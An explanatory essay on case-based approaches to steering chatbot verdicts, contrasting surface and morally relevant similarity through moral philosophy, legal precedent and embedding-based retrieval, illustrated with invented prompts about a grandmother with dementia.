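# Surface similarity and morally relevant similarity in retrieving stored cases

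## How a stored case comes to decide a new prompt

Case-based reasoning means settling a new problem by looking up earlier ones and what people decided about them. Judges in common-law countries reason this way from precedents, and medical ethicists and business schools do something similar with case studies. In the 2020s researchers began to apply the method to the behaviour of chatbots and content-moderation tools. The system receives a new prompt, searches a store of prompts that people have already judged, and uses those judgements to decide what to do. Each record in the store, called a *case*, contains a description of a situation or prompt and the *verdict* people gave on it, such as "help", "refuse", "keep" or "remove".

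The hard part is matching a new prompt to a stored case. The two are almost never identical, so the system needs some measure of similarity. Prompts that share a topic, a setting and half their words can still deserve opposite answers, and the same reasons can justify the same answer to prompts that look unrelated.

### Why use cases when there are written rules

Developers already put real work into the written rules that steer their models. *PolicyPad* (2025), for example, describes 19 online workshops in which OpenAI and outside researchers worked with nine clinical mental-health experts on policies for how a model should answer users' mental-health questions. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a list of principles it calls a constitution.

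A short rule can be hard to apply to a particular conversation. The University of Washington researchers who proposed the case-based alternative ask on their project site what "harmless" would mean for a chatbot in online therapy. A therapist sometimes has to say things that hurt, and the rule alone doesn't settle which of those things the chatbot may say.

Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (*Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025) gives a longer argument for adding cases. He imagines two models given the same new problem. The first has a list of principles that includes justice and fairness, and it interprets those words in whatever sense they had in its training text. The second has a set of cases that illustrate just and fair decisions, and it looks for a pattern in them and extends it to the new problem. Caputo concedes that the second model also relies on a learned sense of the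 words, much as a lawyer knows what the words of a statute mean and still reads the case law. But he expects the cases to make the model more predictable, because they give the values specific content that is known to the people who assembled them.

He sees a further benefit in stored cases, based on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's observation that people can often agree on the outcome of a case without agreeing on the principle behind it. Many people would accept that an internet service should treat a child differently from an adult, though they might give different reasons or none. A store of cases can record that agreement without settling the principle, which matters if the system is to serve people with different moral views.

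Caputo argues this but doesn't test it, and he reports a finding that counts somewhat against it. Anthropic researchers gave a model a single vague principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model did quite well, and it detected harmful content better than a model trained on human ratings of its answers, though more specific principles steered behaviour more precisely. So vague rules work better than one might fear, and the case for adding precedents rests mainly on situations where people want to know beforehand what the model will do.

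Cases would not replace rules either. In the 2026 version of the essay, Caputo borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a sign that bans vehicles from a park. Nobody knows exactly what "vehicle" covers until someone has decided a few cases. But a decided case contains many details, such as the colour of the car and the time of day, and it can't guide later decisions until something indicates which details mattered.

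### Retrieve, select, derive

A developer could train a model on a store of cases. When Caputo drafted his article in 2024, he wrote that nobody had yet done this with the Washington group's approach. The alternative is to leave the model as it is and consult the store each time a prompt arrives. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, divide that process into three steps:

1. **Retrieve.** The system compares the new prompt with the stored cases and passes on the closest few. The number it passes on is the *retrieval window*, written *k*.
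2. **Select.** A *relevance judge*, who may be a person or a language model, reads each retrieved case and decides whether it bears on the new prompt. A case that passes is a *precedent*.
3. **Derive.** The system takes the verdicts of the precedents and turns them into a verdict on the new prompt. If they all say "refuse", it refuses. If they conflict, it needs some rule for combining them, such as a majority vote.

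The selection step depends on whether the argument for the old verdict also applies to the new prompt, not on whether the two verdicts would agree. Chen and Zhang give the example of two legal cases, one involving a minor and the other an adult. Both might end the same way, but the argument that settled the first may not apply to the second, in which case the first is not a precedent for it.

An error at the first step is easy to repair if the system has retrieved a case with no real bearing on the prompt, because the relevance judge can still discard it. If the system misses a case that does bear on the prompt, that case never reaches the judge, which has no way to request it. The third step repairs neither error, because it takes the stored verdicts as correct.

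### Building the store

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to write the cases and collect the verdicts, and they tried out the early stages on requests for legal advice. An OpenAI grant programme on democratic input to AI funded the work.

They began with 33 *seed cases*, questions that a person might ask a chatbot. Many came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a popular mobile-game company says it has millions of users across the United States. Its games are free, and it earns money from small in-game purchases, advertisements, and selling user data, which it discloses in its terms of service. The owner asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

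In August 2023 the team held six workshops over Zoom with 20 legal experts, three or four at a time. Most were lawyers from the US and the UK, and two were law students. The team showed them the seed cases along with five stock types of response, modelled on what OpenAI's GPT models tended to produce:

- a warning that the question may violate content policy
- a refusal that sends the user to a professional
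- a general answer without specific facts
- a specific answer that cites particular laws
- a follow-up question

Experts were to call a type of answer appropriate if they had no concerns about a member of the public reading it. A verdict in this store would therefore be more detailed than "help" or "refuse". The experts then explained which features of the case had led to their choices.

Feng and colleagues call these features *dimensions*. They are close relatives of what researchers in AI and law call *factors*, named features that count for or against a verdict. A University of Washington poster on the project puts the total from the six workshops at 28. For the mobile-game case the experts named five:

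- whether the company operates in states that have privacy laws
- whether the advertising providers also collect data
- whether any of the users are minors
- what kind of data the company collects
- how the terms of service are worded

These five have little to do with games. They could all come up in a question about a fitness app that sells its users' data, and might not come up at all in one about who owns the copyright in a mobile game.

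Thirty-three cases cover only a small range of situations, so the next stage uses a language model, GPT-4, to write variations. The team's prompt gives it a starting case, one dimension, and a number *n*. A larger *n* produces more variations with smaller differences between them. For the mobile-game case, the team chose the advertising providers' data practices as the dimension and set *n* to 3. In GPT-4's first variation, the providers collect no data; in the second, they collect data for their own use but don't share it with the company; and in the third, they collect data and share it with the company. The company, its income and its disclosure to users stay the same in all three.

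Changing one detail makes a new case here. In the third variation, the company receives data about its own users that another firm gathered, and a lawyer would plausibly want to know whether the users agreed to that. A search by topic and wording would barely distinguish the three variations. The original owner also didn't say what the advertising providers do, so each variation supplies information that a careful adviser would have had to ask for.

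GPT-4 altered slightly more than the one detail, though. In the original, the owner asks an open question about strategy, while in all three variations the owner asks about privacy law, advertising rules and user consent by name. If people judged the original differently from a variation, it would be hard to tell whether the data practices or the more specific question was the reason, so it is safer to compare the variations with one another.

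In the last stage, crowd workers see a case with five responses, one of each type, and rate each one from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. They can also edit the cases, which should catch details that the language model got wrong. Feng and colleagues expect some cases to make poor precedents anyway, because they are ambiguous or nobody has a firm view about them.

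The published paper reports no ratings. In an earlier preprint, Feng and colleagues described the public stage as "proposed", and the poster lists a pilot among the next steps. It is therefore only a reasonable guess that people would judge the three mobile-game variations differently.

Feng and colleagues also expect that some prompts will have no closely related precedent in the store, and they plan to add those prompts as new cases. That is sensible when the store really has no relevant precedent, but a system that measures closeness by topic will sometimes miss a good precedent filed under another topic.

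### Who decides which likenesses count

Caputo's main objection to the proposal concerns the dimensions. Any case resembles any other in endlessly many ways, a point he takes from Sunstein, so somebody has to pick the resemblances that matter. In the Washington process the experts pick them, and Caputo finds nothing else in it that would justify the choice. He thinks this narrows the range of views that the store can represent, and that it leaves people unable to predict how a model will extend the cases. His remedy is to drop the expert stage. Members of the public would deliberate about principles, a language model would generate cases that test those principles, and people would judge the cases and explain their judgements. (Caputo has since started working with the Washington team, as he discloses.)

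The remedy has a drawback, because lay people discussing fairness seem unlikely to think of the data practices of advertising providers, which a lawyer would think of at once. The request for explanations is the stronger part of his proposal. If, as Sunstein argues, people can agree on a verdict without agreeing on a reason, the store may hold the verdict without a reason. The system must then work out from the old case's description and label alone which of its features would have to recur in a new one.

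### A grandmother, a father and a friend

Three invented prompts show what can go wrong. The first is new and has no verdict. The other two are stored cases.

- **New prompt N.** My grandmother has early dementia and keeps sending money to a man she met online. Help me write a message, posing as him, that ends it.
- **Stored case A, verdict "refuse".** My father has early dementia. Help me write a message, posing as his bank, so that he signs his house over to me.
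- **Stored case B, verdict "help".** My friend is drunk and wants to drive. Help me write a text that makes him believe his car is at the garage.

Nobody collected these verdicts from raters. They are stipulations, and a reader may dispute them.

A looks much closer to N than B does. A and N both involve an older relative with early dementia, the relative's property, and a message in which the user pretends to be somebody else. This is *surface similarity*, which means likeness in topic, wording, setting or characters. B involves no dementia, money or impersonation.

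B is arguably closer to N than A is in the reasons that bear on the verdict. In both N and B, someone with impaired judgement is about to come to serious harm, and the user wants to deceive them to prevent it and gains nothing by doing so. In A, the user wants to take his father's house by deceiving him. *Morally relevant similarity* is likeness in the features that give reasons for or against the verdict. The purpose of the deception and who profits from it seem to be such features.

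A single word can contribute to both kinds of similarity. "Dementia" helps make A and N look alike, and the condition also matters morally in both. In A it makes the father easier to exploit, which makes the request worse, while in N it is much of the reason to step in at all.

Suppose the system retrieves by topic and wording, with a retrieval window of one, and returns A. If the relevance judge accepts A as a precedent, the system refuses, and the grandmother goes on sending money. A is a *false match* because the system retrieved it for looking like N, although it differs in a feature that changes the verdict. B is a *missed match* because it shares the decisive reasons with N, but the system didn't retrieve it because it looks different.

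Here the two errors occur together because A took the only place, but one can occur without the other. With a window of two and only A and B in the store, the system would retrieve both cases, and the relevance judge could discard A and keep B. In a store of thousands, other cases about elderly relatives and their savings would probably fill the extra places, so the system would miss B even with a fairly wide window.

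A false match can also lead a system to help when it should refuse. Suppose N is in the store with the verdict "help", and the next user also wants a message to a grandmother with early dementia, posing as the man she met online, but wants it to give her a new account number for the payments. The two requests match in nearly every surface detail, and a system that followed the stored verdict would be helping with a fraud.

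People could reasonably object to the comparison between N and B. The friend will be sober by morning, whereas a person with *early* dementia may still be able to make many of her own decisions. A drunk driver endangers strangers, while the grandmother is risking her own money. Impersonating a real man may be worse than telling a lie about a car. Someone who gives these differences enough weight will deny that B is a precedent for N and conclude that the system made no mistake in leaving it out. Someone who would also refuse the drunk friend's companion disagrees with the stored verdict itself. Better retrieval would not resolve that disagreement, because it would only help the system find the disputed verdict sooner.

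## What makes a similarity morally relevant

The drunk friend's case (B) seemed closer to the grandmother's (N) in its reasons than the father's case (A) did. But the user poses as somebody else in N and A, and not in B. Posing seems morally relevant, and if it matters enough, A may be the better precedent.

### Goodman's argument

The philosopher Nelson Goodman held that "similar" means almost nothing until someone specifies the respects in which two things are supposed to be alike. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he considers the obvious definitions. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything else, and if they must share all their properties, nothing is similar to anything else. A third option is to treat two things as more similar the more properties they share.

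Goodman replies that any two things share the same number of properties. He treats a property as the class of things that have it. If the world contained only N, A and B, then N and A would belong together to exactly two classes, {N, A} and {N, A, B}, and N and B would also belong together to exactly two. In a world of *n* things, a class that contains a given pair can include or leave out each of the other *n* − 2 things, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. In a store of 33 cases, any two would share 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion.

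Most of those classes may not be real respects of likeness, but excluding them wouldn't settle the dispute. *Two Conceptions of Similarity* describes David Lewis's distinction between abundant properties, one for every class however arbitrary, and the sparse properties that actually make things alike. A raven and a writing desk both belong to the class of ravens and writing desks, but that doesn't make them similar. If Lewis is right, most of the 2.1 billion are irrelevant to similarity. But posing as someone else and gaining nothing from a lie are ordinary features that a careful reader of N would notice, so they would remain after the arbitrary classes were excluded.

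Goodman also considers counting only the important properties, but he says that importance changes with the context and with who is asking. At an airport check-in, a spectator may group the bags by shape or colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers about destination and owner. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water dyed bright red. The first two look more alike because both liquids are colourless, but for a thirsty person who knows what the glasses contain, the first and third are more alike because both hold water.

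Psychologists have tried to make the notion exact. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding Similarity*, describe Amos Tversky's contrast model, which scores two items *i* and *j* by their shared and unshared features:

similarity(*i*, *j*) = *a* · f(shared) − *b* · f(only in *i*) − *c* · f(only in *j*)

Here *f* measures how prominent a set of features is, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that depend on the task. For simplicity, let *a* be 1 and *b* and *c* be zero, so that only shared features count. Suppose N and A share five features (an older relative, impaired judgement, property at risk, deception, posing) and N and B share four (impaired judgement, deception, a protective purpose, no gain for the user). If each feature counts 1, A is closer to N, by five to four. If the protective purpose and the lack of gain count 2 each, B is closer, by six to five. Hahn and Chater point out that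 neither this model nor its main rival, which represents items as points in a space, specifies which features enter the comparison or how much each should weigh. Goodman's problem therefore remains, as the problem of choosing *f*.

Goodman allows that talk of similarity works well enough where the context fixes the respects in which things are compared. In moral comparison the context seems to fix these partly, since only features that give reasons for or against a verdict should count, but it is hard to find out which features those are.

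### Different verdicts need a difference

Nearly all moral philosophers accept that a person who makes a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about any other case that is like it in the relevant respects. R. M. Hare later called this general requirement *universalizability*. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), he gave the example of calling St Francis a good man while denying that another man was good who had been in exactly the same circumstances and behaved in exactly the same way. Hare thought this was logically impossible.

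The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* traces the name of a related thesis, *supervenience*, to the same book. The thesis is that two actions can't differ ethically without some natural difference between them, which means roughly a difference that one could describe without moral words. If a bank manager's embezzlement is wrong, it could have been permissible only if some other fact had been different.

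Anyone who would refuse A and help with N must therefore point to a relevant difference between them. The cases differ in dozens of ways. For example, A involves a father and a house, while N involves a grandmother and money. Nobody thinks that fathers and grandmothers call for different verdicts, but supervenience doesn't rule that out. Even a complete table that paired every possible situation with its correct verdict wouldn't help much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), defenders and critics of moral principles generally agree that such a table wouldn't amount to a set of principles, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing.

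Law has the same gap. In *Case-based reasoning and law*, Rissland, Ashley and Branting (2006) note that the doctrine of precedent requires courts to decide similar cases similarly but provides no method for determining similarity, which can depend on a person's viewpoint and the outcome they want. For example, a lawyer for the grandchild would call N a rescue, while a lawyer on the other side would call it an impersonation.

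The constraint still has some use, because it holds people to the differences they cite. Suppose someone says that A differs from N because the son profits. Now suppose a third user, who doesn't profit either, wants to pose as a doctor so that his stubborn uncle will take his tablets. Anyone who would refuse him must find another difference between his request and N, or give up the verdict on N.

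### Principles, paradigms and rules of relevance

Defenders of principles say that a feature is relevant when a true moral principle makes it so. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the happiness they produce, cares about posing because of its effects. The grandmother may be heartbroken, or may find out and stop trusting her family. A Kantian would more likely object to the posing itself, because it works by hiding from her what she would need to know to decide for herself. W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, thought there were several basic duties, each of which always carries some weight, and no formula for settling conflicts between them. On his view, the lie in N counts against the message and the rescue counts for it.

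So the answer about posing depends on the principle, and choosing between utilitarianism and Kant is hardly easier than deciding N. Even a true principle might not help in finding the right old case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that explain why acts are right from principles that people can use to decide, and a true principle might only explain. "Buy low and sell high", for example, explains success on the stock market but is useless as advice on what to buy today.

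Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), start from cases instead. *Casuistry* is a method for resolving hard questions of conscience that Catholic moralists developed, mainly in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. A casuist begins with paradigm cases, which have clear verdicts, and moves to harder ones by changing who acted, what they did, or where, when, why or how they did it. In the 1970s, Jonsen served on a US national commission on research with human subjects, and Toulmin worked for it. They report that its members often agreed on what to recommend but not on why, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein describes.

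A casuist might compare N with the case of a swindler who poses as a bank to empty a stranger's account. The victim trusts the supposed sender and loses money, which the swindler gains. N shares the misplaced trust but not the loss or the gain. N also resembles a second paradigm, in which someone hides the car keys from a drunk. Which paradigm is closer depends on how much weight the misplaced trust deserves, and Jonsen and Toulmin rely on practised judgement to decide that. They may be right to, but such judgement is hard to write into a search procedure.

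The legal theorist Frederick Schauer argued in *Precedent* (1987) that a past decision can't determine by itself which later cases fall under it. No two events are identical, so whoever applies a precedent needs what he called rules of relevance to pick out the facts that count. He thought judges were limited in which rules they could choose, because they inherit categories from their language and society, and a grouping that cuts across those categories will seem odd.

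Scott Brewer describes such rules in *Exemplary Reasoning* (1996). One of his examples is an 1896 New York decision about a thief who entered a steamboat passenger's cabin at night and stole his money. Innkeepers were liable for such losses even if they had not been careless, but railways with sleeping cars were not. A steamboat is transport, like a train, but the court treated it like an inn because the passenger pays for a private room, as a hotel guest does, and is just as exposed to dishonest staff. Brewer calls the general rule that connects the shared features to the shared outcome an *analogy-warranting rule*. He also asks for a rationale that explains why the rule is sensible.

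Brewer's account at least makes clear what the two sides in the dispute over posing disagree about. One side can propose the rule "refuse to write messages in another person's name", with the rationale that people need to know who is addressing them. The other can propose "refuse to help anyone trick a vulnerable person out of something valuable", with the rationale that such people can't protect themselves. Both rules fit the refusal in A, but they give different results in N. The account also narrows the gap between Schauer and the casuists, because Brewer thinks that a reasoner usually finds the rule by looking at cases, even though the rule then justifies the conclusion.

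But a short rule works only if the features it mentions matter in much the same way from case to case, and some philosophers doubt that they do.

### A feature that changes sides

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known *particularist*, a philosopher who denies that morality depends on principles. His main argument is *holism* about reasons, which PhilPapers' *Moral particularism* summarises as the view that a fact can favour an act in one situation, be irrelevant in a second and count against the act in a third.

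The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funny remark. That a remark is funny is often a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, its funniness may be no reason to make it, which is different from being a reason that the offence outweighs. In some settings the funniness can be a reason to keep quiet. Particularists call the offensiveness a *defeater*, an audience that will enjoy the joke an *enabler*, and a mood that is gloomier than it should be an *intensifier*, because it strengthens the reason. Someone who filed past remarks under "funny" and looked there for a precedent would find some where the funniness was a reason to speak and others where it was a reason to keep quiet.

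*Jonathan Dancy’s particularism* gives a more serious example. Having borrowed something is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but returning it is wrong if the lender turns out to have stolen it.

Posing might work like this too. In A it clearly counts against helping, because the father would ask his son questions that he wouldn't ask his bank. In N it is more natural to say that posing still counts against the message but the rescue outweighs it, since the grandmother would again be deceived about who is writing to her, which is part of what the man online is already doing to her. A particularist could say that posing counts in favour in N, because the man is quite possibly using a false name himself and can hardly complain, and because a farewell that seems to come from him may be the kindest way to end things, but that seems too generous. Posing by an actor or for a surprise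 party looks more like a real exception.

The simplest reply to holism from defenders of principles is that holism is compatible with principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point to Kant, who arguably held that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act when it is consistent with the moral law and counts for nothing otherwise. The value of happiness then varies from case to case, and a principle describes how. One could write a similar rule for posing, with exceptions for actors and surprise parties. Dancy answers that if holism is true, such principles could hold only by cosmic accident. His opponents say that this depends on what goodness is. If being good simply *is* being a pleasure without malice, it is no accident that pleasure loses its value when it is malicious.

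Another reply counts the surrounding facts as part of the reason. Perhaps the full reason to return the book is that one borrowed it from its rightful owner, and that reason always counts in favour of returning it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records Anthony Price's objection that if reasons are large bundles of facts, the same reason will seldom come up twice. This is a more serious problem for a store of cases than for moral theory, because a feature that appears in only one record can't connect that record to any other.

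Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that the features in Dancy's examples aren't ultimate reasons. One can ask why funniness matters when it does, and the answer may be that it gives pleasure. Posing may likewise matter because of something that counts more consistently, such as betrayed trust or a loss the victim would never have agreed to. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Garrett Cullity defends a middle position, on which some features count for an act in some cases and against it in others, while other features always count the same way.

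Something like Cullity's view seems the most believable, and for practical purposes Dancy's own thesis leaves room for it. Holism is a claim about what is possible, so it allows that some features count the same way in every actual case. Dancy also accepts that a feature can count one way by default. The badness of pain usually needs no explanation, for example, but when pain isn't bad, something must explain why not. Posing plausibly counts against an action by default in the same way.

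### A feature that matters only in some company

Even if posing always counts against a request when it counts at all, one might still misjudge how much it counts. Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. James Rachels did this in 1975 with two men who each stand to inherit if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but his cousin slips and hits his head, and Jones stands by and watches him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself.

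Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked this form of reasoning, which depends on the assumption that a feature that makes no difference in one pair of cases makes none in any other. That would follow if each feature added a fixed amount to the moral total, but features may combine in other ways. *The Significance of Value Additivity*, which discusses the arguments Kagan attacked, gives everyday examples of wholes that differ in value from the sum of their parts: a well-coordinated team of mediocre footballers can beat a team of brilliant individualists, and a knife and fork are far more useful together than either is alone.

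It is easy to make the same mistake with posing as someone else, which can change the verdict in one case and not in another. If the text about the car in B, the case of the drunk friend, came in the garage's name, most people who would help with the original would probably still help, and they might conclude that posing doesn't matter. But suppose a son honestly believes that his father should sell his house and move closer to the family. Helping him write a persuasive letter in his own name seems fine, but a request to write the same letter in the name of his father's bank should be refused.

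This could happen if posing multiplies the harm a message does to its recipient's interests. Suppose it doubles the harm. For the friend, the harm is roughly zero, so doubling it changes almost nothing. If the harm is 10, posing adds another 10. The doubling and the numbers are made up, and the example shows only that a test on the friend's case can't establish what posing does in the father's.

A defender of principles can accept all this, because multiplication is as much a rule as addition. Kagan's argument counts against simple scoring but not against more complicated principles. Selim Berker argues that particularists need such a rule too. If no finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict, he says, it is unclear what "counting in favour" of an act could mean. One can also keep addition by redefining the feature as "posing that turns the recipient's trust against his own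 interests", but this has the same drawback as the bundled reasons, because the narrower feature will appear in fewer cases.

### The circularity objection

This leads to an objection to learning from stored cases at all. The stored verdicts are supposed to show which features of a situation matter, but a case must be retrieved before anyone can apply it to a new prompt. Retrieving it by its morally relevant features requires already knowing which features those are, and then there is nothing left to learn from the cases. Without that knowledge, the search has to rely on something else, such as topic or wording, and will find the right case only by luck.

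Goodman made nearly the same point at the end of his essay. He wrote that when philosophers use similarity to explain something, it tends to turn out either that the explanation doesn't need similarity or that the similarity has to be explained by the thing it was supposed to explain.

A common reply is that cases and principles can correct each other. Goodman himself had said this about logic in the 1950s, when he wrote that people give up a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they won't change. John Rawls later used the term *reflective equilibrium* for the corresponding state in ethics, in which principles and judgements fit each other. This is not a vicious circle, because neither the cases nor the principles have to be right at the start. Cases can also add content to principles. Rissland and colleagues describe SIROCCO, a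 program that retrieved past cases and principles for problems in engineering ethics. Its developer, Bruce McLaren, compared the program with and without its case knowledge and found that past decisions helped to fill in the meaning of the general principles.

When the method is applied to posing, a store with only A ("refuse") and B ("help") fits two rules equally well: "refuse if the user poses as someone else" and "refuse if the user profits at the recipient's expense". The two rules give opposite answers for N, and adjusting them against A and B cannot decide between them. Goodman also illustrated this with a graph on which a straight line and a curve pass through the same row of points but diverge exactly where the next point should go.

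A judgement on N would break the tie, but nobody has judged N. Other cases could break it instead. If people also approve of a message in which the sender poses as a landlord to send a violent ex-husband to the wrong town, then the simple rule against posing is false. Adjustment therefore has to happen mostly in advance, on cases people have already judged, and it works only if the store contains the right contrasts. It may also have different results for different people. Someone who starts with a strong objection to impersonation could keep the rule and add an exception for violent men.

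Perhaps the morally relevant features could be inferred from enough verdicts. Hahn and Chater describe a precedent in psychology called multidimensional scaling, a statistical method that takes people's judgements of how alike various pairs are and infers the dimensions behind them, without the researcher needing to know those dimensions beforehand. Verdicts are less informative than similarity judgements, because two requests can both deserve "refuse" for unrelated reasons.

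The number of verdicts a learner needs depends on who is right about holism and addition. Suppose every case has 20 features, each present or absent. If each feature always adds the same amount, the learner has 20 weights to find. If the features can interact in any way, each of the 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, needs its own verdict. McKeever and Ridge argue that the truth must be closer to the first possibility. People with good judgement can often handle situations they have never met, which would be hard to explain unless a limited number of features, defeaters and enablers operated in regular ways. Critics reply that moral skill may be less reliable than that, and may fail when a situation is new enough. The critics' point is more worrying for a store of cases, because people would most want a precedent when a prompt is very unusual.

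The objection also assumes that one must be able to *say* which features matter before searching by them. Competent speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. John McDowell describes moral knowledge in a similar way, as a trained ability to see situations in a certain light. A person, or perhaps a model, could learn such an ability from many verdicts and then use it to find particular cases. That avoids the circularity, because the knowledge used in the search does not come from the case it finds. But mistakes are then hard to trace, since nobody can identify the rule that produced them.

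Another reply, perhaps the better one, is to question a weaker assumption. We can know that a feature is worth checking without knowing how it affects the verdict, just as a doctor can know that a patient's age affects the dose without knowing the dose. Similarly, a search could treat posing as significant without assuming that it always counts against a request, or that it always counts equally. It would return the cases of the father, the man with the stubborn uncle, and the violent ex-husband, and a reader could compare how posing affects the verdict in each. It would return the case of the drunk friend only if someone had also marked the purpose of a deception as worth checking, or earlier verdicts had shown that it was.

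## Nearest neighbours in embedding space

The easiest way to search a store of cases is to compare *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a trained model produces, one list for each case. The system returns the stored cases whose embeddings are most like the new prompt's. Nobody has to mark features as worth checking or interpret the individual numbers, most of which nobody could interpret.

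### From text to vote

The lists are long. DistilBERT, a small and fairly old language model, produces 768 numbers for a text, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a 2025 model, produces 2,560. The system embeds every stored case once and keeps the results. When a prompt arrives, the system embeds it too and compares its list *u* with each stored list *v* by *cosine similarity*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

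The dot product *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. |*u*| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *u*, which is its length when drawn as an arrow. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

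The system keeps the *k* closest cases and lets them vote. Each verdict *y* gets a score:

score(*y*) = Σ *w*(*c*), summed over those of the *k* closest cases *c* whose verdict is *y*

In a plain majority vote, every weight *w*(*c*) is 1. In a weighted vote, *w*(*c*) is the cosine between the case and the prompt, so closer cases count for more. The verdict with the highest score wins. This procedure has no relevance judge, so every case it retrieves counts as a precedent.

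This example applies the method to N, the request to pose as the man who is taking a grandmother's money. The store contains A, B and two new cases, C and D. All the cosine similarities are invented.

| Stored case | Verdict | Cosine with N (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A: pose as the bank so that a father with dementia signs over his house | refuse | 0.82 |
| C: write to the bank as a grandmother with dementia, to raise the user's allowance | refuse | 0.77 |
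| D: write a note reminding a grandmother with dementia not to give out her card number | help | 0.74 |
| B: tell a drunk friend that his car is at the garage | help | 0.41 |

With *k* = 1, the system uses only A and refuses. With *k* = 3, it refuses by two votes to one. With *k* = 4, B is included and the vote is tied, but the weighted scores are 1.59 for "refuse" and 1.15 for "help", so the system still refuses. In a store of thousands of cases, B would probably rank too low to be included.

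The vote can also be correct by luck. Suppose C were another harmless reminder note, with the verdict "help". Then *k* = 3 would give two votes to one for helping with N, which is arguably correct. But reminder notes involve no deception, so they have no bearing on whether this deception is acceptable. The same two notes would probably be close to the request for a message that gives the grandmother a new account number, and the system would then help with the fraud by the same vote.

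### Why anyone would use it

Embedding search is fast and works at a very large scale. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, mention DPR, a model that searches about 20 million passages with only 768 numbers for each. A store of moral cases would be tiny by comparison. The method also needs no list of features, so nobody has to name the dimensions of a case before the search can run.

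The topic of a request often determines the verdict. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the closest stored cases will be other requests about nerve agents, nearly all of them refused, and the subject is the main reason to refuse. Cosine similarity works well on such prompts however they are worded. It works badly on topics where people have approved some requests and refused others, which are also the ones where a written rule is hardest to apply.

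In *MOKA*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) use this kind of search to help a model identify the moral content of events in news articles. Their system embeds the passage and finds the three closest scenarios in each of several collections of situations that people have judged. It then gives the model the passage along with these scenarios and their labels, rather than taking a vote among the labels. The system did better than those they compared it with, though retrieval was only one of its parts.

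### What the training rewards

An embedding model learns its numbers from pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, or a sentence and its paraphrase. Developers mostly use a *contrastive* objective, which raises the cosine between partners and lowers it between texts that aren't partners. Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024), in *Morality is Non-Binary*, give a common version. For a text *x* with partner *x*⁺:

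loss = −log [ exp(cos(*x*, *x*⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(*x*, *y*)/τ) ]

The sum runs over *x*⁺ and the partners of all the other texts in the same training batch. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how much small differences in cosine affect the loss. The loss is small when *x* is much closer to its own partner than to the other texts' partners.

Suppose τ is 0.1, *x* has a cosine of 0.8 with its partner, and the batch contains only two other candidates, at 0.3 and 0.2. The fraction is then 0.99 and the loss about 0.01, so the model has almost nothing left to learn from this example. If *x* is about dementia and the other two are about football and tax, the model can reach that point by recognising the subject alone. Suppose instead that the text at 0.3 is replaced with one at 0.75 that is also about dementia but contradicts *x*. The loss rises to 0.48, and the model can reduce it only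 by learning what distinguishes the contradiction from the true partner. Developers call a wrong answer that looks right a *hard negative*.

Most recent embedding models do train on hard negatives, but the usual way of collecting them can exclude the most useful ones. Developers search a large collection for texts that score close to *x* and treat them as wrong answers. Some of those texts will be right answers that nobody labelled, so developers discard the closest. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes a set of retrieval models for page images, keeps only negatives that score below 95 per cent of the true partner's similarity. If the partner scores 0.80, it discards any candidate at 0.76 or above. This is sensible for document search, where a near-copy of the right answer is usually right too. In a store of cases, the same filter can discard near-copies with the opposite verdict,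 which are the negatives the model would need in training.

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to another, older cause, the distributional hypothesis, which holds that one can learn what a word means from the words around it. "Withhold" and "administer" appear in much the same sentences, so a model that learns from context tends to place them close together.

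### One changed word

A *minimal pair* is two nearly identical texts that deserve different verdicts because one relevant detail differs. N and the version with the new account number nearly form a minimal pair. Researchers have rarely tested embeddings on moral minimal pairs, but they have measured the effect of reversing an ordinary sentence's meaning while keeping most of its words.

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 embedding models this way. One of their examples is "The snake bites the tiger", with the paraphrase "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". A program parses the original into a graph of who does what to whom, makes one change to the graph, and turns it back into a sentence, here "The tiger bites the snake". A model fails if it scores the altered sentence at least as close to the original as the paraphrase. The failure rates were:

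- 31 per cent when the program replaced a word with its opposite
- 29 per cent when it added a negation
- 21 per cent when it swapped two roles
- 10 per cent when it removed a detail
- 9 per cent when it replaced a word with a more general one

The models got most of the comparisons right, even for the hardest edit. They were mostly small models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A high place on a public leaderboard didn't guarantee a good result. The top small model on a popular leaderboard in October 2024 came about twentieth of the 29.

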